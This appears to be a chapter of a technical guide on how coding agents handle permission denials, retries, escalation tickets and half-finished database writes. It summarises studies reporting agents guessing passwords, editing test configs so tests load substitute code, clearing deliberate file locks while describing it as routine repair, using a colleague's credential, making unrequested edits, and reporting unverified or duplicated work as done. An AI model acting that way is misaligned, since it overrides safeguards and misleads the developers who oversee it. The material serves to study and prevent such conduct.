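6. Repeat a read-only command once after a few seconds. If it then works, the fault was probably transient.

None of these checks is conclusive by itself. For example, the shell's `test -w` command can report that a file is writable even though Landlock would refuse the write, because Landlock doesn't cover that kind of check. If the agent still can't identify the cause, it should tell the developer which explanations remain.

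For "relation "orders" does not exist", one query separates the likely causes:

```sql
SELECT schemaname, tableowner,
       has_schema_privilege(schemaname, 'USAGE') AS may_use_schema
FROM pg_tables WHERE tablename = 'orders';
```

If the query returns no rows, the agent is probably connected to the wrong database or has the wrong table name. If `may_use_schema` is false, the role lacks permission to use the schema. If it's true, the table is probably in a schema that PostgreSQL doesn't search by default, and the agent should include the schema in the table name.

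An agent can also check for hidden rows in PostgreSQL. After `SET row_security = off`, a query fails if a policy would have filtered its results. The setting doesn't let the agent read the hidden rows, so it's a safe way to find out why a table looks empty.

The developer can run some checks that the agent can't. On macOS, `codex sandbox macos --log-denials` runs a command in OpenAI's Codex sandbox and logs what the sandbox refused. A command that only reads is safer for this test, because any write the sandbox allows will still happen.

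### What a better error would contain

Most of these checks would be unnecessary if the program that refused an action reported the reason in a fixed format. Suppose the agent tries to edit an existing migration script. At present it may get only "Read-only file system". A more useful error would include these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Refused by | The container's file mounts |
| Rule | Existing migration scripts are read-only |
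| Target and operation | Write to `migrations/0041_refunds.sql` |
| Will retrying help? | No |
| Who can grant access? | The developer |
| Did anything change? | No |

The first two fields prevent the agent from fixing the wrong thing. The fourth distinguishes a persistent barrier from a temporary fault. The last matters after a failed write, because part of the change may have gone through.

Some existing tools provide parts of this. *nono 0.63.0*, another program for running commands under restrictions, records the path, type of access and reason for each denial, and for some denials suggests a setting that would allow the action. *clash 0.5.1* returns a message that the sandbox blocked the command and that the model should not retry until someone updates the policy. Cloudflare gives each error in its sandbox service a code, related details and a recommended check. For instance, when a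 program takes too long to become ready, Cloudflare advises checking whether it's still running before starting another.

A detailed error can reveal too much. A public web service shouldn't reveal to strangers which private repositories exist, but the developer's own harness can safely explain its rules to the agent. The harness should also keep the error's fields separate from the command's output. Otherwise, a malicious script could print a fake error saying that the developer had approved full access.

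The field for granting access needs similar care. The message from clash includes the command that would add a rule to the sandbox, which is convenient for a person, but an agent might run the command itself. The error should name the person who can decide, and the agent's access shouldn't allow it to change the policy.

Until harnesses provide such errors, the developer can add the missing explanations to the project's instruction file. For the rename, this takes four sentences:

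> `.git` and the existing migration scripts are deliberately read-only, so if you get "Read-only file system" for one of those files and think you need to change it, ask me. My home directory is deliberately unavailable too, so you will get "No such file or directory" for it. The only server you can reach is the test database, so a failed lookup for any other name means that the container blocked it. If you get a PostgreSQL error that you must be the owner of a table, check that you are connected to the test database, then tell me.

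## Deciding whether to retry, work around or stop

Once the agent has a likely cause for a failure, it can make two mistakes in choosing what to do next. Over-persistence means continuing to try after the agent's own observations show that it needs outside help. A premature handoff means stopping before it has checked the cause or retried an operation that failed because of a temporary fault.

### Four responses to a failure

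Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, sort failures by the work that is still possible. Applied to the running task, their categories give this rule:

| What the agent has found | What it should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A transient fault | Retry within a limit, then carry on | The test database refuses connections while it restarts |
| Work it can do but can't verify | Finish, save the changes and label them as unverified | The agent can edit `orders.py` but can't read the tests |
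| A persistent barrier | Check the options it has been given, then hand over | The test login doesn't own `orders`, so it can't rename the column |
| A mistaken task | Confirm the mistake, change nothing and report it | `orders` already has a `customer_id` column and no `cust_ref` |

More than one row can apply at once. An agent that can't run its migration can still update the code. It should do that before handing the task over, so that the developer gets one report instead of several.

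An agent should check its own earlier commands before telling the developer that a task was mistaken and there was nothing to do. If it is asked to rename a database column and finds that the column already has the new name, it may have renamed the column itself in an earlier attempt whose confirmation was lost.

### How many times to retry

Chen and colleagues tested a fixed retry rule with one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. When Git or the sandbox returned certain errors, the harness tried up to two more times, after waits of one and two seconds. It repeated a command only if it was on a short list of harmless queries. For any other command, it ran something simple such as `pwd` to check whether the sandbox was working again, and the model then decided how to continue. The harness never repeated an edit automatically, because the first attempt might have gone through.

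The retry rule didn't significantly increase the number of tasks solved. There was little to gain, because the model had already recovered from every temporary sandbox fault without it. The injected faults also lasted only one or two calls, so the experiment doesn't show how many times an agent should retry during a real outage.

Limiting retries by count alone works poorly. If the test database takes a minute to restart, three attempts within three seconds will all fail, and the agent will report a persistent barrier that is gone by the time the developer reads about it. For the rename, a reasonable limit would be three connection attempts spread over five minutes, with the agent editing code in between.

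### What agents do at a barrier they can't remove

Chen and colleagues built ImpasseBench to measure when agents stop. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and gave each run one of 12 blockers or, for comparison, none. Six of the blockers are persistent barriers, such as source files that the agent can't write to. Three prevent testing but still allow edits, two are temporary faults, and one is a report of a bug that doesn't exist. Two of the blockers work with only some of the tasks. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for asking a person for help. Each run was limited to 80 steps, and there were 19,371 runs in total.

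For each blocker, the researchers listed the observations that together justify a diagnosis. A script then found the first step at which the agent had made all of them. A single read-only file system error is enough for a diagnosis. Diagnosing a missing package requires both a failed import and a failed attempt to install it. Diagnosing a lost sandbox requires three connection errors in a row, because a temporary outage clears after two.

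Under persistent barriers, agents using the basic tools gathered enough evidence to understand the problem in 98.6% of runs. This took about 7.5 steps on average, and they then made another 38.9 tool calls. Some of those calls were probably reasonable, since an agent may still look for a permitted alternative. But 34.0% of runs continued until the budget ran out, even though the tool for ending a task let agents finish honestly by marking their work as unverified.

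In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that only the administrator account could change. The agent had sufficient evidence at step 13 according to the detailed record, but at step 5 according to the paper's opening illustration. It began guessing passwords at step 69. At step 74 it changed a test configuration file so the tests would load substitute code, and it was still working when the harness stopped it at step 80.

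Agents handled mistaken tasks even worse. When the reported bug didn't exist, they said so and left the code unchanged in only 10.7% of runs. When they couldn't read the tests, they marked their work as unverified at the end of 12.1% of runs. Not all of the other runs ended in false claims, because an agent can sometimes check its work in another way. Across the benchmark, Chen and colleagues could confirm or refute only 54 of 5,674 claims that work had been verified.

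### A tool for asking a person

The added tool, `escalate_to_human`, ends the run and files a ticket describing the problem and the help needed. It came with an instruction to use it for persistent problems that the agent couldn't resolve inside the container. Under persistent barriers, it made a large difference:

| After sufficient evidence | Basic tools | With the escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
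| Average further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests include guessing passwords, reading protected credentials, and removing, skipping or subverting existing tests, whether or not the system refused them. In the paired runs under persistent barriers, every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. This suggests that agents turn to such methods when ordinary repairs have failed.

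Shorter runs also leave less time for unsafe requests. With the basic tools, about 1.0 runs contained an unsafe request for every 1,000 calls made after the evidence, compared with 0.4 with the escalation tool. Run length therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, although it could explain more if most unsafe requests come late, as they did in the Gemini run. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the escalation tool from the effect of its instruction.

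The models differed greatly. In this table, the percentages are shares of each model's runs under persistent barriers, with the basic tools and then with the escalation tool:

| Model | Further calls with basic tools | Change with the escalation tool | Hit the run limit | Made an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% |
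| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | −42.4 | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | −30.4 | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | −4.2 | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | −0.9 | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

A model's ability to repair code is a weak predictor of whether it stops in time. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 43.1% of the tasks that had no blocker, the lowest share of any model, but almost never used up its budget. Haiku solved 59.8% and used up its budget in nine out of ten blocked runs.

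A harness that stops agents for repeating themselves would catch only some of the cases where they keep making calls after the sandbox has failed. When the sandbox failed early in a run, 79.3% of Kimi's later calls exactly repeated calls it had made since evidence of the failure appeared. Only 5.9% of Haiku's did, because it kept trying new commands.

The escalation tool helped little when a package was missing. Agents filed a ticket in only two of those 264 runs, perhaps because a missing package looks like something they can replace. But when the source files belonged to the administrator account, the share of runs that ended correctly rose from 17.9% to 72.9% with the tool.

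### The ten premature handoffs

Giving agents a way to stop also made a few of them stop too soon. In one temporary fault, the sandbox rejected two calls and then worked again. With the escalation tool available, agents handed the task over in ten of 816 such runs, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5. All ten runs left the code unchanged and failed the tests.

Terra handed over in nine of the 15 runs where an edit failed first, and in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. The runs weren't assigned at random, so the editing tool may not be the cause. An agent may be more likely to read a failed edit as a refusal.

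In 14 other runs, Terra and Kimi kept working after an edit failed. All 14 runs produced a code change, and eight passed the tests. In ten of them, the model never used the editing tool again and worked through the shell instead. This workaround was legitimate because the sandbox had broken down briefly and nobody had forbidden the edit.

Ten in 816 is about 1.2%, far less than the 27-point fall in exhausted budgets, but temporary faults are probably much more common than persistent barriers in ordinary work. If an agent met 100 temporary faults for every persistent barrier, it would hand over too early more than four times for every exhausted budget the tool prevented. The tool could still be worthwhile, because a needless ticket takes the developer a few minutes, while an agent that guesses passwords can do real damage. To avoid needless tickets, the tool's instruction should tell the agent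 to retry, or to run a harmless command, before it files one.

### A monitor for models that ignore the tool

Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of its runs under persistent barriers. Chen and colleagues tried to help it by adding a monitor to the harness that applies fixed rules to the agent's commands and their output. If the monitor finds, for example, that a file belongs to an administrator and that an edit and a permission change to it were both refused, it adds a message that combines these observations. The message prompts the model to consider what work is still possible and provides a ticket template with the recorded errors and attempts filled in, but the model still decides what to do.

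The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with five persistent barriers each. Both versions of the harness had the escalation tool. When the agent handed over, a script removed the barrier and let the agent continue with its remaining steps.

| Barrier | Handoffs in 102 runs, without → with the monitor | Solved after the script removed the barrier |
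|---|---|---|
| Source the agent can't write to | 4 → 79 | 2 → 43 |
| Source the agent can't read | 12 → 51 | 4 → 26 |
| Read-only file system | 2 → 14 | 0 → 7 |
| Full disk | 3 → 14 | 1 → 9 |
| Sandbox lost early | 62 → 59 | 32 → 26 |
| All five | 16.3% → 42.5% | 7.6% → 21.8% |

The monitor nearly tripled the share of tasks solved, mostly by helping the agent with files it couldn't read or write. It sends no messages about a lost sandbox, because repeated connection errors don't show whether the outage will last.

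The gain depends on someone removing the barrier. A script removed it immediately, but a developer might take hours or decide to keep the restriction. The researchers tried this monitor only on Qwen3-Coder 30B, which had rarely used the escalation tool.

Chen and colleagues could not establish whether the monitor harms ordinary work. On 149 tasks without a barrier, agents solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most three percentage points, but the monitor failed that test because their data couldn't rule out a loss of nearly 11 points. The monitor sent no messages in those runs, so the observed difference is probably due to chance.

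### Telling an alternative route from a bypass

When one route is blocked, an agent may take another if it stays within the user's limits and leaves the restriction in place. An agent defeats the restriction by removing the protection, using someone else's identity, or reaching the forbidden result another way. At PocketOS, for instance, the agent got past a credential error by using a token from an unrelated file.

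| What blocks the agent | An alternative within its authority | A bypass |
|---|---|---|
| An existing migration script is read-only | Add a new script | Make the old script writable, or replace it |
| It can't download a formatting tool | Format the file by hand | Fetch the tool through a program that still has network access |
| The test login doesn't own `orders` | Finish the code and report the problem | Look for a login with more rights |
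| The read-only test of the heading in `monthly.sql` fails | Correct `monthly.sql` | Make the test runner skip the test |

A workaround can defeat the purpose of a restriction even if it leaves the restriction in place. Suppose another team has locked a shared file because several programs depend on it. If an agent edits a copy of the file and points its project's code at the copy, the original stays locked, but the project now runs code that the other team never approved. If the agent can't tell why a restriction exists, it should ask before working around it.

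*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) applies this distinction in detail to locked files. An agent may investigate the lock, report it, draft the change elsewhere with a clear label, or give the user the commands to run. Unlocking the file counts as a bypass even if the edit is small and correct, the lock looks accidental, or the agent later admits what it did.

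Chen and colleagues are more lenient, treating an attempt to change a file's permissions as a reasonable check and the system's refusal as part of the evidence for stopping. This works in ImpasseBench because the attempt fails, but on a developer's laptop it would often succeed and remove the protection. The stricter rule is safer there, and it only requires the developer to answer one question.

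### Locked files and a colleague's credential

To test agents in realistic situations, Lim and Neo took 100 recorded sessions between developers and Claude Code, cut each one partway through, and had a second model, the auditor, continue it. The auditor wrote the user's messages and the results of tool calls, and the model under test wrote the agent's part. A judge model scored only what happened after the cut. Testing three models in three scenarios gave 900 audits.

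In one scenario, the user asked for a change that required editing a locked file, and the edit failed because the file was read-only. The models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra most often. In one run, Terra found the setting used to deliberately lock the file, cleared it and continued without asking. It described each step as routine permission repair, so a user skimming the log could have missed that it had removed a safeguard.

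In another scenario, the service rejected the user's credential while the agent was submitting code, and a colleague's valid credential was nearby. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that switching accounts might be risky and did it anyway. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

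In some sessions the agent never found the credential, so the low rate of credential use doesn't show that agents usually avoid using one they find. Lim and Neo don't report how often agents used the credential in the sessions where they found it.

In the remaining scenario, the user only asked questions about the code. Kimi K3 made changes anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, about twice as often as the next highest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

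### The effect of a written ban

The agents in the locked-file scenario could have mistaken the lock for a fault. To test this, Lim and Neo repeated the scenario with a project instruction that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then did not try to get around the lock in any of the 100 sessions, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13.

For Terra and DeepSeek, the bypasses seem to have been mostly due to the missing instruction. Even with no bypasses in 100 sessions, though, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Kimi K3 sometimes acknowledged the rule and broke it anyway. In one session it called the rule a hard constraint, then concluded that it had to "work around it". In another it changed the file's permissions, reread the rule, and put the new code in a different file.

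It is therefore worth telling any model that the old migration scripts are deliberately read-only. Some models also need a lock they can't remove, such as read-only container mounts that the agent has no permission to change.

### What simulated tool results can't show

The auditor in these experiments had no access to the full project and invented the output of every command. The audits therefore show what the models tried to do, but not whether those attempts would have worked. A real sandbox might have stopped them, or the harness might have asked the user for approval. A real error message might also have contained a clue that the auditor left out.

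A judge model found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. When it compared each type with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and audits that a model had written from scratch 29% of the time. The model under test voiced suspicion that the situation was artificial in only five of the 900 audits.

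However, the recorded sessions came from Claude Code and none of the models tested was Claude, so each model was continuing another model's work, which may have changed its behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the auditor and the judge, and it is related to one of the three models it judged. A person checked the judge's verdicts on ten locked-file sessions. Eight of the sessions had enough information to decide, and the person agreed with the judge on all eight.

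ImpasseBench, by contrast, ran commands in real containers that actually refused them, but its tasks were artificial and nobody was available to answer questions. The two studies also define a bypass differently. Lim and Neo count changing a locked file's permissions as a bypass, while Chen and colleagues count it as a permitted check. This helps explain why the first study reports rates around 90% and the second reports at most 18%.

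### Four ways to handle a denial

The harness or framework can also set what an agent does after a refusal. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents that use web pages and other online services. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading a calendar for January. Before each call, AC4A checks whether the permissions the user has granted cover everything the call needs. If they don't, it refuses the call and shows the user what is missing on its dashboard.

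After a refusal, the agent follows one of four modes:

| Mode | What happens next | Who grants new access |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks for the missing permission | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the resource, or asks how to proceed | Nobody, unless the user decides to |
| Infer | A model drafts the missing permission and waits for approval | The user |
| YOLO | A model drafts the permission and puts it into force, and the agent retries until the call succeeds | The model |

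Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure, as long as the user also writes the permissions. Infer saves the user that work, but an attacker could plant text that leads the model to draft an overly broad permission. Sharma and Grossman say YOLO offers no security beyond its log, and recommend it only for experiments or where a record of what happened is enough.

Infer is riskier than it looks if people approve its drafts as readily as they approve other prompts. Ask can also request more access than the task needs, because the application's developer decides how precisely to describe each call. For example, a call to fetch events from 1 January to 15 February might require access to both months in full.

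The modes are instructions in the agent's prompt, so the agent may not follow them. Even then, AC4A refuses the call until the user grants the permission, except in YOLO mode. But AC4A controls only the calls that pass through it, and a coding agent with a shell might bypass it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, not with a coding agent.

For the column rename, Ask is the right mode while the developer is at the keyboard. During an unattended run, Skip is better, because the agent can finish the code and list the blocked step in its report. YOLO would let the agent get past every restriction after a short delay.

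### Writing a handoff the developer can use

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, agents filed 3,150 tickets under persistent barriers. GPT-5.6 Terra rated all but one of them, without being told which model wrote each. It rated 74.1% as giving the recipient enough information to act on and 25.9% as needing clarification.

Nearly all the tickets fully described the blocker, the help requested and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress, such as what it had changed and whether it had tested the result. The ticket form probably contributed, because it had fields for the problem, the evidence and the attempts, but none for completed work.

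Some models asked for help often but wrote many insufficient tickets. Kimi K2.5 filed a ticket in 82.0% of its blocked runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were rated sufficient. Terra filed one in 93.7% of its blocked runs, and 92.1% of its tickets were rated sufficient, but Terra was the judge for every model's tickets, including its own. The ratings measure completeness, not accuracy, because the judge was given only the task and the ticket.

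A harness can improve accuracy by filling in the facts it has already recorded. In the monitor experiment, a stricter standard required a supported diagnosis, a complete ticket, and errors and attempts that matched the record. None of the 510 runs without the monitor met that standard, compared with 108 of the 510 runs with the monitor and its template.

Suppose the developer has recently restored the test database from a copy, and the `postgres` administrator account now owns `orders`. The agent finishes the code, but its migration fails. It could hand over with this report:

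| Field | Report |
|---|---|
| Blocker | I can't rename `cust_ref` in the test database. PostgreSQL returned `must be owner of table orders` (code 42501). |
| Evidence | I am connected to the database `shop_test` as `agent_test`. PostgreSQL's catalogue lists `postgres` as the owner of `orders`. |
| Attempts | I ran the migration once, then checked the connection and the owner. I haven't looked for another login. |
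| Changes made | I replaced `cust_ref` in `orders.py` (11 places) and in three test files. `monthly.sql` now reads `customer_id` but keeps the old heading. I added `migrations/0042_rename_cust_ref.sql`. Nothing is committed. |
| State of the database | Unchanged. `orders` still has `cust_ref` and has no `customer_id`. |
| Unverified | The migration has never run successfully. 14 tests that don't use the database pass. The other nine fail because the column still has its old name. |
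| Help requested | Please make `agent_test` the owner of `orders` in the test database. I don't need administrator rights or access to production. |
| Resume when | The catalogue lists `agent_test` as the owner of `orders`. |
| Remaining work | Run the migration, run all the tests and check the heading in the report. |

In its request, the agent should name the smallest change that would help. If it had written "I need more database permissions", a developer in a hurry might have made `agent_test` an administrator, which would have given the agent a way out of the container.

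The report should also make sense without the rest of the session, because a colleague or a new agent may take over the task. Whoever continues the work should recheck the owner and the column names before running the migration, since someone may have changed the database while the task was waiting.

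## Recovering when a change may be half-finished

When PostgreSQL rejects a rename with an error, the agent can report that `orders` still has its old column. After a timeout or a dropped connection, the agent doesn't yet know whether the rename never ran, took effect without the reply arriving, or is still running. It has to find out which before it tries again.

Checking the data once may not be enough to tell whether a write failed. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that when an agent finds no change, the write may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished but not be visible yet. A retry completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

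### How often agents repeat a write that worked

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured this with six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment. The test system interfered with individual writes and kept a hidden record of every completed action, so it could count duplicates. Each task told the agent to do everything exactly once. Six of the nine models were what Li calls frontier models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They produced these results:

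| What happened to the write | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply went missing | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an internal error | An error | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | A success message | 74% |

The frontier models nearly always checked before retrying, which worked when the check could show what had happened. Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of runs after a missing reply and 47% after a false error. The 74% figure mostly reflects how few of the simulated services could recognise a repeated request, so it isn't an estimate for real services.

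The instruction to act exactly once also helped. Without it, the share of runs with duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could show whether the change had happened. Developers can therefore benefit from adding a line such as "if you don't get a reply, check whether the change happened before repeating it".

Agents rarely noticed their duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed.

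### When reading the data back isn't enough

If an agent checks for a write that is still running, it finds nothing and sends the write again. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can avoid this. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when the first write never ran, which means it must resend the write within that time. If the first write is instead delayed by an hour, the agent can observe only the same things during those ten minutes, so it resends the write then too, and both writes take effect.

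Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. It can then check safely at:

`time sent + longest possible delay + time before a change becomes visible`

When the delay was 90 seconds, a rule that assumed a delay of at most 60 seconds finished the task without duplicates in 43% of runs, and one that assumed at most 120 seconds did so in 99%. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a rule that assumed an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, which took 50 minutes on average.

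A misleading check can be worse than no check. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the frontier models usually asked a simulated person what had happened, and they duplicated 13% of the affected writes. When a service offered a misleading lookup, they trusted it and duplicated about 30%. However, the simulated person always knew what had happened, and a real developer might not.

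PostgreSQL is easier to deal with than most web services, because the agent can find out whether its earlier statement is still running. After reconnecting with the same login, it can run:

```sql
SELECT pid, state, query FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = current_user AND pid <> pg_backend_pid();
```

This lists the login's other sessions. Once the old session is gone, nothing it started can still take effect, so checking the table reliably shows whether the change went through.

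### Operations that are safe to repeat

An idempotent operation has the same result whether the agent runs it once or several times. Setting an order's status to "shipped" is idempotent, but adding a row usually isn't, because each attempt adds another.

A price rise shows what can go wrong. Suppose the shop raises all its prices by 10%:

`UPDATE products SET price = price * 1.10;`

If the reply goes missing and the agent runs the statement again, prices rise by 21%, because 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.21. The prices themselves don't reveal the mistake. A price of £12.10 could be £11.00 raised once or £10.00 raised twice. The shop could make the operation idempotent by keeping the old prices in a separate column and always calculating from those:

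`UPDATE products SET price = old_price * 1.10;`

Copying `cust_ref` into `customer_id` is idempotent as long as nothing else changes either column. If the shop's new code corrects a customer number in `customer_id` only, a second copy would overwrite the correction with the old value. `ADD COLUMN IF NOT EXISTS` can also be repeated, but it raises no error if the existing column has the wrong type.

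Some client libraries retry automatically after a timeout, before the model sees any error. When Li added such retries to the simulated services, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn off automatic retries for any write that isn't idempotent.

### Request keys

A service can make almost any request safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique value that the client generates and sends with the request. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action.

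Suppose the agent asks a hosting company for a new server to rehearse the migration on, and the request times out. A second request might create a second server that is billed separately. If the company supports idempotency keys and both requests carry the same one, it creates only one server, even if the first request was still running when the second arrived.

In Li's main experiment, only billing and one social media service accepted idempotency keys. When Li added key support to every write that wasn't already safe to repeat, agents used keys in 98% of runs without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed writes that an agent repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates among delayed writes came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. The harness should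 therefore create the key itself, save it before sending the request, and reuse it for every attempt.

Keys expire, and *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that the draft internet standard for them lets each service decide how long to remember a key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, uses 24 hours by default. If the agent's request times out on Friday afternoon and the developer resumes the session on Monday, a service with that default would treat a retry as a new request. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) states that an expired key doesn't justify a retry. Instead of retrying on Monday, the agent has to look for the server that the first request may have created.

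### What a transaction guarantees

A database transaction groups several statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. The client opens it with `BEGIN` and ends it with `COMMIT`. If the connection drops before the server receives `COMMIT`, the server rolls everything back. If it drops just afterwards, the changes stay. The client may see the same error in both cases, so although a transaction prevents half-finished changes, the agent may not know whether its changes were saved.

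PostgreSQL allows most schema changes inside a transaction, so a migration that adds `customer_id`, creates a constraint and then fails leaves the table as it was. MySQL commits each schema change immediately, along with any earlier changes in the same transaction. If a MySQL migration fails at its third schema change, the first two remain, and rerunning the script fails at the first. The agent has to list the existing columns and continue from there.

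PostgreSQL has exceptions too. `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, which builds an index without blocking writes to the table, can't run inside a transaction. If it fails, it leaves an invalid index that someone has to remove.

Rolling back a database transaction doesn't undo what a script did outside the database. If the script charges a customer and then rolls back, the charge stands. If the script runs again, the customer pays twice until the shop refunds one of the charges.

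### A lost connection in batch 137

Suppose the team has chosen the slower method for the column change, and the agent is rehearsing it on a restored copy of production. The database has two million orders, with IDs from 1 to 2,000,000. The agent copies the customer numbers in 200 batches of 10,000 rows, each in its own transaction, so that a failure undoes at most one batch. If it used a single transaction, a dropped connection near the end would undo all the copying.

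The agent first creates a table to record its progress:

```sql
CREATE TABLE copy_progress (
  batch integer PRIMARY KEY,
  finished_at timestamptz DEFAULT now()
);
```

Each batch then runs as one transaction, which also adds a row to that table. This is batch 137:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO copy_progress (batch) VALUES (137);
UPDATE orders SET customer_id = cust_ref
WHERE id BETWEEN 1360001 AND 1370000;
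COMMIT;
```

The connection drops while the agent is waiting for a reply. Batches 1 to 136 have copied 1,360,000 rows, and batch 137 may or may not have copied another 10,000. The agent reconnects, looks for its old session and then queries `copy_progress`:

| Old session | Row for batch 137 | What happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Present | The batch committed | Start batch 138 |
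| Gone | Absent | The server rolled the batch back | Repeat batch 137 |
| Still running | Absent | Nothing is decided yet | Wait, then check again |

The agent should check the session before the progress row. Otherwise, the batch could commit between the two queries, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the server had rolled it back.

Even an agent that made this mistake couldn't apply the batch twice. The `batch` column is a primary key, so PostgreSQL allows only one row for batch 137. If the old session is still running, the second `INSERT` waits. If the old session then commits, the second attempt fails with a duplicate-key error and changes nothing; if it rolls back, the second attempt goes ahead. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) uses the same method for agent actions in general, inserting each action's ID in the same transaction that carries out the action.

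The progress row has to be in the same database and the same transaction as the copied values. If the agent instead wrote a line such as "137 done" to a text file after each commit, the connection or the agent could fail between the two steps, leaving the file wrong. Repeating a batch would usually do no harm when copying customer numbers, but in the price rise it would raise the prices of 10,000 products by 21% instead of 10%.

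The record shows that a batch committed, but not that the values are right. At the end, the agent should count the rows where the two columns differ, which should be zero:

`SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE customer_id IS DISTINCT FROM cust_ref;`

In production, customers will also place orders during the copy. Those orders have IDs above 2,000,000 and aren't in any batch, so the shop's code has to start filling both columns before the copying begins.

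### Why preventing duplicates doesn't complete the recovery

A request key makes a retry harmless, but an agent that has just restarted may have no record that a retry is needed. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested the two problems separately. The full version of Xu's harness recorded each action before sending it, attached a key, and checked the target database after a crash. In 200 cases with a crash or a repeated request, it repeated no actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117 actions.

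Xu then removed parts of the full version. Without the check after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but the harness couldn't determine whether the write had happened in any of the 100 crashes that followed a successful write. Without the record of actions, none of the 170 completed writes had a matching entry, and successful recoveries fell from 300 to 200 out of 300.

The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the version with no safeguards. This matters little for an agent that makes a few hundred tool calls in a session, because the model takes much longer to produce each call than the harness takes to handle it. Xu used constructed tasks and a small SQLite database on one machine, so the counts show how the parts of this harness work but don't measure how often real agents fail.

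### Replacing a file in one step

Files have no transactions, but a program can still avoid leaving one half-written. This command, which looks like a reasonable way to update `orders.py`, destroys it:

`sed 's/cust_ref/customer_id/g' orders.py > orders.py`

The shell empties `orders.py` to prepare it for output before `sed` has read it. A safer command writes a temporary file and then renames it:

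`sed 's/cust_ref/customer_id/g' orders.py > orders.py.new && mv orders.py.new orders.py`

On Linux and macOS, a rename within one file system happens in a single step, so any program that opens `orders.py` gets either the complete old version or the complete new one. Across two file systems, `mv` copies the file and then deletes the original, and this process can stop partway. The new file may also have different permissions from the old one. A rename also protects only one file at a time. If the agent stops after updating `orders.py` but before updating the tests, both files are intact, but the tests no longer match the code.

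### What Git and snapshots can restore

Git can restore earlier versions of committed files, but it has none for untracked or ignored files, such as the new migration script. `git stash`, which sets changes aside, also leaves untracked files in place unless the user adds `-u`. Because the agent in the container can't write to `.git`, the developer should commit before the session starts and whenever the agent finishes a part worth keeping.

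Git won't restore the test database either. If the developer restores the old `orders.py` after the agent has renamed the column, the code will query the old name, `cust_ref`, and fail.

A snapshot records a whole disk, container or database at one moment, so it includes untracked files and changes nobody expected. Caper uses one to undo commands that its reviewing model rejects. But restoring a snapshot also undoes every other change made since it was taken. If the shop restored production at 10:00 from a 9:00 snapshot, it would lose an hour of orders.

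A snapshot of a running database also has to capture all its files at the same instant. If a script copies them one after another, the server changes some of them during the copying, and a database restored from that copy may not start. PostgreSQL has its own tools for backing up a running database.

### How Gemini CLI reportedly lost a folder of files

An agent can also go wrong by assuming that a failed write succeeded. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's terminal coding agent, had destroyed his files this way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and presents it as his allegation.

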